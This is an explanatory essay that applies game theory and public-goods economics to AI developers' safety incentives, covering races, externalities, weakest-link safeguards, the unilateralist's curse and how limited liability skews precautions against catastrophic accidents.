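# Collective action problems in AI development and safety: who is in the group and what each member gains

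## What is a collective action problem, and what must be specified before one can be found?

A collective action problem arises when all members of a group would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. For example, fishing fleets may empty a sea they all depend on. Writers on artificial intelligence apply the term to the companies and states that build the most capable AI systems. A developer that spends extra months on testing may lose customers and staff to one that skips the tests, and if all of them skip the tests, each keeps roughly its old place in the market with a more dangerous product. The Harris School of Public Policy at the University of Chicago, reporting on a model of firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work), describes a "classic collective-action problem" in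 which the firms may prefer a slower and safer race, but competition makes it hard for any one of them to slow down alone. Many people go further and call the race a prisoner's dilemma, but *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects that label.

Rival developers may hurry because each is better off when all hurry. They then have nothing to solve among themselves, whatever the rest of the world thinks, so their hurry alone isn't evidence of a collective action problem. To tell whether they have one, we need a model in which we specify five things.

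A model of a collective action problem needs players, which are the companies, states or persons whose choices it includes. People who feel the effects of those choices but make none in the model are outsiders. The model also needs a list of the choices open to each player. The examples below allow only two, Careful and Hasty, which is a drastic simplification. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies can invest any amount in responsible development, and can fall short without ever deciding to. Each player also needs a payoff for each outcome, a number that represents how good the outcome is for that player. The number can stand for profit or for anything else the player cares about. Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, treat companies as pure profit-seekers only as a worst case, which they say they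 do not find plausible. The model must also specify what each player knows about the others' payoffs and what it expects them to do. Finally, whoever builds the model has to say whose payoffs count in judging an outcome good or bad, which is easy to forget because the arithmetic can be done without it.

### Four games between two developers

The four tables below show payoffs for two developers, A and B. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. Every table uses the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 0, and only their arrangement differs.

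These payoff tables can be analyzed by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. A cell is an equilibrium if A would do no better in the other row while B stays put, and B would do no better in the other column while A stays put. An equilibrium can still be a very bad outcome for the players.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B careful | B hasty |
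|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A hasty | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 4 from haste. If B is hasty, A gets 0 from care and 2 from haste. Haste is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to be hasty and get 2 each, although both would prefer to be careful and get 3 each. A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which defecting is best for each player whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and they seem to have taken it as a counterexample to the view that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. The mathematician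 Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

**Stag hunt**

| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hasty | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

With the 4 and the 3 swapped, a developer prefers shared care to a lead won by haste, and the game is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. In the original story, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can settle for a hare alone. Cooperating is best if the other player cooperates, and not cooperating is best if the other does not, so the cell where both are careful and the cell where both are hasty are both equilibria. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to study AI safety risks, describes the careful equilibrium as payoff-dominant and the hasty one, which it calls "mutual safety", as risk-dominant. This vocabulary can mislead here because the hunter's safe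 choice, the hare, corresponds to the developer's Hasty, which guarantees a payoff of at least 2.

A's best choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B being careful. Being careful gives A an expected value of 4*p*, while being hasty gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Being careful is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than two thirds.

**Chicken**

| | B careful | B hasty |
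|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A hasty | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game swaps the 2 and the 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, so mutual haste is now the worst outcome for both developers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, illustrates the game with the usual story of two cars driving at each other, in which each driver can go straight or slow down and steer around. The game has two equilibria in which one developer yields and the other does not. In a third, each developer chooses at random, picking Careful two times in three, so both choose haste one time in nine. A gains from haste when it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above two thirds, so reassuring A that B is a responsible company makes A less careful. Askell and colleagues generally count trust among the things that help cooperation, but they make an explicit exception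 for games of this type.

**Deadlock**

| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| A hasty | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Deadlock switches the 3 and the 2 of the prisoner's dilemma. Haste is still best for each developer whatever the other does, but both now prefer mutual haste to mutual care, so they face no dilemma. In *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, a study of cooperation between states, Oye (1985) holds that the concept of cooperation does not apply to Deadlock. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) says that defection in Deadlock yields "the socially preferred outcome", which is right if society consists of only the two players.

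In both Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, an observer sees two developers rushing and neither willing to stop. The games differ in whether both developers would have done better had both been careful, which nobody observes. A modeller's choice of which losses to include can therefore determine which game it is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between Safe and Unsafe over many rounds, and a single round is Deadlock. Over a whole race, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe would get 68 each if nothing went wrong, but unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. If the final risk is *r*, they can expect 68(1 − *r*) points each, which is less than 59 once *r* passes 1 − 59/68, or about 13 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, they can still expect more than two safe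 players, at 61.2 points each. At 20 percent, they can expect only 54.4 and would both have done better to play safe, even though Unsafe remains the tempting choice in every round.

### What the definition requires

The definition at the head of this section follows Askell and colleagues, who weakened one that the philosopher Jon Elster had drawn from the economist Thomas Schelling. Elster required that everyone do better when all cooperate than when none does, and that each do better by not cooperating "regardless of what others do". Askell and colleagues keep the first condition and change the last phrase to "given what we expect others will do".

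More games qualify as collective action problems under the weaker condition. The prisoner's dilemma qualifies under both versions. The stag hunt fails Elster's second condition because a developer facing a careful rival does best to be careful too. It meets the weaker condition whenever both developers put the chance of the other's care below two thirds. Chicken meets the weaker condition when both put that chance above two thirds, which is odd because each then expects the other to give way. Deadlock doesn't qualify under either version because it fails the first condition.

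The weaker definition seems more useful for AI, where so much of the discussion is about what a rival will do. But it makes the existence of a problem depend on beliefs as well as payoffs, so two developers whose interests haven't changed can have a problem after an alarming rumour and no longer have one after a credible inspection. The problem can even rest on a mistake, and Askell and colleagues accept that correcting the mistake would then solve it. Reassurance can't solve a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs themselves have to change. Askell and colleagues therefore rank the stag hunt as the easier of the two. Any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but only some adjustments that solve the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma.

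The first condition requires that *each* member gain from cooperation. Suppose A would get 6 and B 1 if both took care, while each would get 2 if both rushed. Care produces more in total, 7 against 4, but B prefers haste, so by this definition the pair has no collective action problem. A could create a common interest by giving B 2 in return for its care, which would leave A with 4 and B with 3. Askell and colleagues mention such redistribution as a way for players to bargain towards a solution.

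### Externalities, public goods and free riders

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the one who acts. Askell and colleagues give the example of a brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall cars in 2018. The fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Their AI example is software that helps courts decide who waits for trial in jail. Its biases are more likely to hurt the accused than the authorities that buy it.

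Counting externalities changes which outcome in the Deadlock table has the higher total. Suppose outsiders lose 5 under mutual haste and nothing under mutual care. The developers still prefer haste, which gives them a combined 6 rather than 4, but including the outsiders lowers the total for haste to 1 and leaves care at 4. The public therefore has a serious problem even though the developers have none. Diagnosing a prisoner's dilemma, as in the four games, only requires comparing each player's own payoffs with one another. Adding a developer's gain to a bystander's loss also requires a common unit, and people can dispute which unit to use.

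A public good is non-excludable, meaning that nobody can be kept from using it, and non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. A lighthouse is an example. A theatre performance is a club good, which is excludable but non-rival. Fish in the open sea are a common-pool good, which is rival but non-excludable. In AI, a computer chip is a private good, both excludable and rival, and access to a model by paid subscription is close to a club good. A published method for making models safer is a public good, as is the absence of a catastrophe. Safety research does not always fit neatly into the category of public goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford paper, observes that some safety measures also make AI systems more capable, which gives the owners of those measures a reason to withhold them.

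Public goods are prone to free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the reasoning: if others produce the good, I will have it without contributing, and if they do not, my contribution will not bring it about, so either way I am better off not contributing. The contribution may be money, effort or restraint, as when a factory limits its smoke or a developer holds back an untested system. Free riding is only one kind of collective action problem. Another is Chicken, in which a clash over who gives way endangers the good outcome.

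Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that collective action problems get worse as groups grow. Suppose a contribution costs 10 and yields benefits worth 30, spread evenly over the members. In a group of two, a contributor gets back 15 and gains even if the other member contributes nothing. In a group of ten, a contributor gets back 3 and loses 7, though each member would gain 20 if all ten contributed. Olson called a group privileged if a member would gain by providing the good alone, and latent if any member could stop contributing without a noticeable effect. Intermediate groups fall between the two, and one member's withdrawal from them is noticeable. The example divides a fixed benefit among the members, so it does not apply to a pure public good, where one member's share does not shrink when others join. For such a good, the effect of size has to come from Olson's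 other point, that people in a large group don't notice when one member fails to contribute.

The few leading AI companies look most like an intermediate group, if outsiders or rivals can see which of them are cutting corners. Their customers and the public are latent groups. Olson expected small, cohesive interests to prevail over large, loosely organised ones in a democracy, which suggests that the people who bear most of an externality may be the worst placed to organise against it.

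### Where interests align and where they part

de Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the literature that applies these ideas to AI and found it poorly grounded in the social science behind them. They use "collective action" broadly, for the actions of two or more agents that combine to achieve a result, whether or not anything stands in the way. Their main distinction is between situations in which individual and group interests mostly align, such as the adoption of a common technical platform, and situations in which they diverge, such as competitive races.

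People whose interests align can still fail to coordinate. Two friends agree to meet at the cathedral, and one goes to St Patrick's while the other goes to St Brendan's, because they lacked information and not because they disagreed. Choosing a common standard usually involves some conflict, since each company would like the standard to be its own, but even the loser usually prefers a shared standard to none. Contestants in a race have conflicting interests, though this is easy to miss because they want the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes symmetric objectives, as when each agent wants a prize that only one can win, from a common interest, which requires identical preferences over outcomes, as in a team that wins or loses together. Two developers who both want to be first therefore have no common interest in who is first, though they may well have one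 in both surviving the contest.

The review also covers how many actors a good result depends on. One company can publish a safety method for all the others to use, but a dangerous capability stays off the market only if every company that could build it refrains from releasing it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where de Neufville worked, writes in its summary of the review that AI races might bring beneficial AI sooner, but become dangerous when the individual interest in speed diverges from the collective interest in safety.

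Whether a situation is a collective action problem depends on who is in the group. In his own account of the review, de Neufville (2021) refers once to the best outcome for "the group as a whole" and elsewhere to the interests of society. For Askell and colleagues, the group is the companies, so a race to the bottom on safety is a collective action problem only if it leaves the companies themselves worse off. In the Deadlock table with outsiders, the companies' interests diverge from society's, but this is not a collective action problem in Askell and colleagues' sense because the companies are not worse off.

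Whether climate change is a collective action problem depends on who is in the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding treats it as a free rider problem among nations, which last long enough to suffer from their own emissions. Among individuals, it argues, the old and rich burn the fuel while the young and the future poor suffer most of the harm. Those who pass the harm on would not have been better off had they all shown restraint, so there is no collective action problem among individuals, and the entry concludes that the situation "is worse than that". Similarly, Askell and colleagues say that AI may harm future generations, who cannot penalise the companies responsible.

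## Whose interests count as the group's, and whose conduct decides the outcome?

Solving a collective action problem is good for the members of the group, but it can hurt people outside it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war. Each seller cuts its prices to win customers from the others, but once all have done so, each has roughly its old share of the market and earns less. The sellers would all be better off if they agreed to stop, but their customers would pay more, which is why competition law forbids such agreements.

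Pollution can also be a collective action problem between companies, as when factories foul a river they all draw water from, but then the public loses too. Askell and colleagues class a race to the bottom on safety with pollution, provided that it leaves safety "below what is socially optimal and below what AI companies would prefer". Either half of that condition can hold without the other, so there are four cases. The table compares the outcome when every developer tries to undercut or outpace the others with the outcome if they all held back.

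| | Outsiders gain | Outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers lose** | Price war: developers undercut one another's subscriptions until none makes a profit | Race to the bottom: all skip tests, and the accidents hurt bystanders and drive customers away from the whole industry |
| **Developers gain** | Harmless hurry: all rush out low-risk software that finds security holes | Contentment with low safety: all sell image generators without safeguards, and people can no longer trust what they see online |

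The developers have a collective action problem only in the two cases where they lose. Developers who are content with low safety are in Deadlock, so they have no reason to make a pact. Outsiders can't easily make them pay for the harm, because it is spread thinly and, as Askell and colleagues say of declining trust in online sources, it may be difficult to hold any one company liable. In a price war, the developers want a pact, but outsiders should hope they never reach one.

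A race to the bottom and contentment with low safety look the same from outside, as the prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock do, because developers in both cases are inclined to skip safety tests. Heckathorn, whom Askell and colleagues quote, distinguishes what an actor prefers to do itself from what it prefers others to do, which helps to tell the two cases apart. A developer caught in a race to the bottom would accept a rule that binds every developer at once, while a contented one would at most like a rule for its rivals.

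Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies want risk levels closer to the social optimum. They cite the companies' ethics teams, voluntary principles and calls for regulation. The teams and principles are weak evidence, since a company satisfied with current risk levels could have both. Calls for regulation are better evidence. Microsoft, for instance, asked for a law that would make companies invest in safeguards on facial recognition, and the law would have bound Microsoft too. But a large company may support a rule because it burdens smaller competitors more.

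### Widening the group

"Outsiders" can have opposite interests. For example, when both developers in the prisoner's dilemma table hurry, their customers get newer and cheaper products, while bystanders, who buy nothing, are harmed by the accidents. This example adds the two developers' payoffs together, and all the numbers are invented.

| Payoff to | Both careful | One hasty | Both hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
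| Developers | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Customers | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Bystanders | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| **Developers and customers** | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| **Everyone** | 10 | 6 | 7 |

Both developers will be hasty, as in any prisoner's dilemma. If only the developers count, this is a failure, because they get 4 points instead of 6. If their customers count too, it is a success, with 13 points instead of 10. Adding the bystanders makes it a failure again, with 7 points instead of 10. If two hasty developers also produced a cure worth 5 points to people not yet born, haste would be better than care, by 12 points to 10. If they instead left those people a danger, care would be better by an even wider margin.

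In the table, mutual care is both the developers' joint optimum, which maximises their combined payoff and leaves out everyone else, and the social optimum, which maximises the combined payoff of everyone affected. The two coincide only because the bystanders' loss from mutual haste is large enough. If the bystanders lost 2 instead of 6, the total payoff from mutual haste would be 11, haste would be the social optimum, and developers who agreed to be careful would be acting much like sellers who fix prices.

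The bystanders' loss is also the figure people are least likely to agree on. A loss of 6 could represent a 1 percent chance of a disaster with a loss of 600. Someone who accepts every other figure but puts the chance at 0.4 percent gets an expected loss of 2.4 and a total of 10.6 for haste, which is higher than the total for care. The bystanders would still be worse off under haste, and the model doesn't require the customers to compensate them.

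None of this changes what the developers want if the disaster doesn't harm them. Askell and colleagues note that companies will not treat a failure as an externality if it also harms them or their customers, though they may still give it too little weight. When a disaster also harms the developers, part of the loss moves from the bystanders' row to theirs.

### Groups within groups

Most people belong to several groups, one inside another. An engineer belongs to a team, a company, a country and humanity. If she keeps quiet about a failed test so that a launch can go ahead, she is cooperating with her colleagues, who all gain from the launch, and defecting against the public. Taking the test results to a regulator would mean cooperating with the public but defecting against her company.

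Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, draws on the theory of international political economy to argue that states often have an incentive to rely on powerful corporations instead of constraining them. A government may therefore not take the side of the larger group. Reis also argues that some AI workers are actors in geopolitics. If both claims are right, the staff of a few companies may matter to people far beyond their own country. Reis offers the claims as a position to argue over, and they don't settle whose side the staff would take.

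The same conflict can arise between companies in different countries. Suppose two countries have two AI companies each, and the companies in one country pool their chips to overtake those in the other. Each company that pools gains 2 points, and each foreign company loses 3. If the foreign companies respond by pooling their own chips, all four companies have gained 2 and lost 3, which leaves them 1 point worse off than at the start. Pooling is still the better choice for each pair, whatever the other pair does. Cooperation within each country is thus defection in a prisoner's dilemma between the countries, and all four companies would have done better if the two in each country had distrusted each other too much to share chips.

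Many people think a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. In this example, the home companies gain 4 in total from pooling and the foreign ones lose 6, so a government that approves it must weigh a foreign loss at less than two thirds of a domestic one. A government that gives foreigners half weight still cares about them. But if both governments give half weight, both will approve pooling, and the result will be worse by their own standards than if neither had.

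National law can solve a problem between companies without solving the one between countries. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so strict rules in one country may only lead others to compete for the companies with lenient ones. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, similarly note that if everyone defers to national law on risky projects of any kind, the country that thinks best of a project is the most likely to allow it.

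*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* notes that a good can be public within a community, a city, a country or a region. A country that gives a safety tool to all its own companies but bans its export has made a public good at home that looks like a club good from abroad. The Oxford paper raises concerns about this kind of exclusion and mentions the Biden administration's January 2025 limits on the international transfer of AI technology, which could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots".

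### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Whose care prevents losses depends on how the members' efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which individual contributions to a public good can combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies them to the reliability of computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defences. If the city has one wall whose strength depends on all the builders' work, safety depends on the *sum* of their efforts. If attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, safety depends on the smallest effort, the *weakest link*. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the largest effort, the *best shot*.

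Suppose that developers A, B and C put 8, 5 and 2 units of effort into safety.

| | Formula | Safety | If A adds 1 unit | If C adds 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 + 5 + 2 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest link | min(8, 5, 2) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Best shot | max(8, 5, 2) | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Under weakest link, A's extra unit is wasted, and so are most of the units it has already spent. A would do better to pay for an improvement at C.

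The table treats efforts as fixed, but developers can adjust to one another. Suppose 8, 5 and 2 are instead the levels of overall safety at which A, B and C would each stop adding to it. Varian shows that under the sum rule, the developer that cares most about safety relative to its costs then provides all of it. A provides 8 units, and B and C provide nothing because safety is already above their stopping levels, so total safety falls from 15 to 8. Under best shot, Varian also has A provide 8 and the others nothing, although two developers that could each do the job may wait for each other, as in Chicken. Under weakest link, nobody will go above C's level of 2. A and B can't free ride, because if either did less than C, safety would fall for everyone, including itself.

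Adding a developer can therefore raise safety under the sum rule and lower it under weakest link. A fourth developer that would pay for 10 units raises safety to 10 under the sum rule and leaves it at 2 under weakest link. If it would pay for only 1 unit, safety stays at 8 under the sum rule and falls to 1 under weakest link. Each new entrant may be unusually careful, which matters under the sum rule, or unusually careless, which matters under weakest link.

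Many of the everyday harms of AI fit the sum rule. If every developer's filters stop some of the fraud attempted with its models, the total amount of fraud depends on all of them. Preparation for accidents that get past everyone's safeguards may also fit it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that leading developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the capacity to respond together when prevention fails. Whoever invests in that capacity bears the cost, while the benefit is spread widely, so Mengesha expects too little investment. The argument draws on nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure.

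Discovering how to make a powerful system safe looks like a best-shot good, because one success is enough. AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies the future of AI, applied a classification by the economist Scott Barrett and compared the technical problems of safe superintelligence to defence against asteroids. One country may find such a defence worth paying for alone, so somebody probably will. AI Impacts's prediction assumes that governments lead AI development and that no race distracts them. But a discovery protects people only if developers use it. If the method makes a system slower or more expensive, and a single system without it could cause a catastrophe, then adoption is a weakest-link problem.

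Safeguards against misuse are close to a weakest-link problem, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try one model after another and needs only one that complies. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest in which the defenders are only as good as their weakest member and the attackers are as good as their strongest. In that model, the attackers with the most to gain may leave the work to one with less to gain. Applied to AI, this would mean that defenders can't count on the most obvious suspect being the one who attacks. Protecting dangerous models from theft is also a weakest-link problem if several companies have them. Barrett classes securing nuclear materials the same way.

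### How hopeful is the weakest-link case?

Economists have often found weakest-link goods encouraging, because nobody gains by free riding. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, quotes the simplest version from a textbook. Two players can each give up 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 only if both contribute. Each nets 1 if both contribute and 0 if neither does, while a lone contributor loses 1. This is a stag hunt, in which contributing is worthwhile if the other player is more than 50% likely to contribute.

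If everyone must contribute and the players decide independently, each player must be more confident in every other player when the group is larger. In a group of three, each player must think every other one at least 71 percent likely to contribute, since 0.71 squared is about one half. In a group of ten, the figure is 93 percent. The group can fail even if nobody in it is selfish, because doubt about one member can be enough to keep the others from contributing.

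Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed in the laboratory the theory's prediction that people free ride least under weakest link and most under best shot. Their players moved one after another, which makes the weakest-link game much easier. Varian shows that when the second player can see what the first has done, the only equilibrium is the one with the most safety. AI developers, by contrast, often have to decide without seeing how much their rivals are really spending on safety.

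Developers may also not know what safety costs their rivals. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study weakest-link goods whose providers each know only their own costs. They find several equilibria, as in the simple game, but even the best is inefficient. The simple game has several equilibria partly because of its extreme assumption that only the lowest contribution counts. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, finds a single equilibrium for "weaker-link" goods, where low contributions matter most but higher ones still help a little. Preventing AI misuse may be a weaker-link good, since an attacker who has to search for a careless developer loses time and may give up.

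Brooks raises a more basic objection. In Hirshleifer's example, each inhabitant of a low-lying island builds part of the sea wall, and the lowest part determines whether everyone is flooded. Brooks points out that a nervous inhabitant could build a wall around his own land. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. He can enclose his half with a wall three times as long as one side of the island, and his neighbour can then enclose hers with two more side-lengths. Protecting the whole island together would have taken only four, so private protection takes more wall, but it does not depend on the neighbour's diligence. A hospital can likewise secure its own computers against attacks that use a careless company's model. No one can protect themselves separately from a catastrophe that reaches everyone, so the weakest-link model still applies to that kind of risk.

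### The unilateralist's curse

In the cases so far, the weakest link has been the member who cares least about safety or pays most for it. Bostrom and colleagues show that one member of a group can do harm even if every member cares only about the common good. For example, several laboratories might each be able to publish the weights of a powerful model, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run it. Each laboratory publishes if it estimates that publication would do more good than harm. Some laboratories will overestimate the net benefit and others will underestimate it. Only one needs to publish for the weights to become public, so the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting excess of action the *unilateralist's curse*.

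In their model, an initiative has a true value *V*, and each of *N* agents sees *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, then one agent correctly rejects a harmful initiative with probability *F*(−*V*). All of them reject it with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*, so the chance that somebody goes ahead is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose an action's true value is −1 and agents' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single agent goes ahead by mistake 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is 40 percent with three agents and 58 percent with five. Bostrom and colleagues say that this chance passes 50 percent at four agents, but the formula gives 49.9 percent.

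The unilateralist's curse is not a collective action problem as defined above. An agent who judges the initiative harmful expects no gain from going ahead, and the one who acts does so because it is mistaken about the facts. Paying agents to be careful or fining them for selfishness would not address that mistake. Companies do have private interests, which make the curse worse. If each of the five agents also expected a private gain of 0.5 from acting, a smaller error would be enough to make it act, and the chance that someone acts would rise from 58 to 84 percent.

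The result depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. If the laboratories all relied on the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistake, and the chance would stay at 16 percent however many there were. AI developers read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors probably overlap a lot. The figures for independent agents are therefore better read as an upper limit. But a group that makes the same mistakes is also less able to correct them by discussion.

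Bostrom and colleagues first consider sharing evidence as a remedy. This isn't always possible, because the information may itself be dangerous, and informed people may still disagree. An agent can also correct for the unilateralist's curse alone. It should estimate an initiative's value on the assumption that everyone else has decided against acting, because only then does its own decision change the outcome. If initiatives' true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and estimation errors have the same standard deviation, each of two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1.

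Another remedy is to leave the decision to the group. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person able to act decide for everyone, returns the chance of a mistake in the example to 16 percent. A majority vote among the five lowers it to about 3 percent, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake independently. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists suspended their research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and they kept to the moratorium until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

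Requiring unanimity would replace the bias towards action with a bias against it, because any one member could block a worthwhile action. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. An agreement to slow AI development that takes effect only when all five parties sign would face it too. If the agreement's true value is +1, and the parties judge it with the same errors as before, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 58 percent.

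Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which asks people in such situations to act alone less often, but they admit that the historical evidence for it is mixed. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, believing that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. But many people who defied their contemporaries were right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay posted online in reply, argues that unilateral action has mostly been good. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. If so, the advice depends on whether a field already leans towards caution or towards action. They think the curse is more likely to do damage in fields that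 reward whoever is first, such as science.

The hardest case Bostrom and colleagues discuss is that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the war in Vietnam. Most of the officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might come out differently if it included outsiders. Whether to count outsiders also matters when two of three agents want to go ahead with something that almost all of the millions it would affect oppose. A vote among experts may also be skewed if it includes only those able to act, since some people never developed the ability because they thought the project a bad idea. In AI, a vote among the leading developers would leave out every researcher who declined to build AI systems because they seemed too dangerous.

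## Where do a developer's interests and the public's part, and in which direction?

A developer without rivals can't have a collective action problem, because it has nobody to cooperate with. It can still choose a different level of safety from the one the public would want, since it bears only part of the harm from an accident and keeps only part of the benefit from its product. A developer that escapes most of the harm tends to go too fast, while one that misses out on most of the benefit tends to go too slowly or never start. Having rivals adds a further reason to hurry.

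### Customers, courts and regulators

Askell and colleagues argue that AI departs in several ways from the textbook case of a perfectly working market, in which a company would make its products as safe as they should be in order to earn more. In such a market, customers who knew that a product was risky would pay less for it or buy something else, and an accident would damage the company's reputation.

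Customers have to know how risky a product is before they can punish a careless company. Passengers can't inspect the software that flies their plane, and Askell and colleagues expect most buyers of complex AI systems to be just as unable to judge the risk. Buyers could learn from products that fail, but only after someone has been harmed, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Askell and colleagues also think that a company able to keep out all competitors would have weaker market incentives for safety, though it would still have some because customers can decline to buy.

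Liability law could make a company pay for harm to outsiders as well as customers. In 2019 Askell and colleagues found it uncertain who would pay when an autonomous system injures somebody. They also point out that liability works only if the law keeps up with the technology and courts can enforce their judgments after the accident. A large enough catastrophe would prevent that enforcement.

Regulators can act before an accident, but they need to know how dangerous a system is, and often even the developer doesn't know. Nobody can test a large neural network on every possible input. A regulator who has to guess may be too strict or too lenient, and Askell and colleagues warn that bad rules can even increase the danger. Some failures also happen faster than any official can react, as when automated trading crashes a stock market within minutes. When Askell and colleagues wrote, there was little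 law aimed at AI. Governments have passed more since, but passing laws doesn't by itself give regulators the information they need about which systems are dangerous.

These are reasons to expect weak incentives, but Askell and colleagues don't measure how weak. The drug industry gives some grounds for hope, because drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety work. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, AI companies' incentives may improve as the industry ages. But drug regulators can demand trials that measure a drug's effects fairly well, whereas Askell and colleagues thought in 2019 that people's ability to measure an AI system's harms was extremely limited.

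### Losses larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it has. Askell and colleagues mention in a note that companies may therefore give too little weight to the worst accidents, and the effect can be large.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion is about to release a system that could cause an accident costing $1 trillion. Without precautions, the chance of the accident is 4 percent. Spending *x* million dollars on precautions divides that chance by 1 + *x*/100, so the first $100 million halves it and each further halving costs more. The company's expected cost is its spending plus the chance of the accident times the $10 billion it would lose. The expected cost to everyone combined is that spending plus the chance of the accident times $1 trillion. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

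| Spending on precautions | Chance of accident | Company's expected cost | Everyone's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 400 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 2% | 300 | 20,100 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 | 10,300 |
| 900 | 0.4% | 940 | 4,900 |
| 1,900 | 0.2% | 1,920 | 3,900 |
| 3,900 | 0.1% | 3,910 | 4,900 |

The company does best to spend $100 million and accept a 2 percent chance of disaster. The public would want it to spend $1.9 billion to bring the chance down to 0.2 percent.

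In this example, full liability doesn't help. A court could order the company to pay the entire trillion, but it would collect only the $10 billion that the company already expects to lose. If the accident cost $10 trillion, the public would want about $6.2 billion of precautions, and the company would still spend $100 million. If the accident cost less than $10 billion, a fully liable company would buy exactly the precautions the public wants. The cap on losses therefore distorts precautions only against accidents that cost more than the company can lose, and the distortion grows with the size of the accident.

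The company in the example cares only about money. Managers at a real company might also fear for their own lives or dread causing a disaster, and Askell and colleagues expect motives other than profit to mostly make developers more careful.

### Benefits the developer doesn't keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States after the Second World War captured only 2.2 percent of the surplus from innovation, which is roughly its value to society minus the cost of producing it. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The returns from innovation* (2004) quotes the economist Don Boudreaux as saying that society therefore pays $2.20 for every $100 of welfare it gets. Nordhaus admitted that the figure may look implausibly low for so inventive an economy, but NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a digest of his paper, explains that it fits another puzzle, the low profits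 of American companies. Over 40 years, corporations outside finance earned an average of 5.9 percent a year after tax, very close to their cost of capital.

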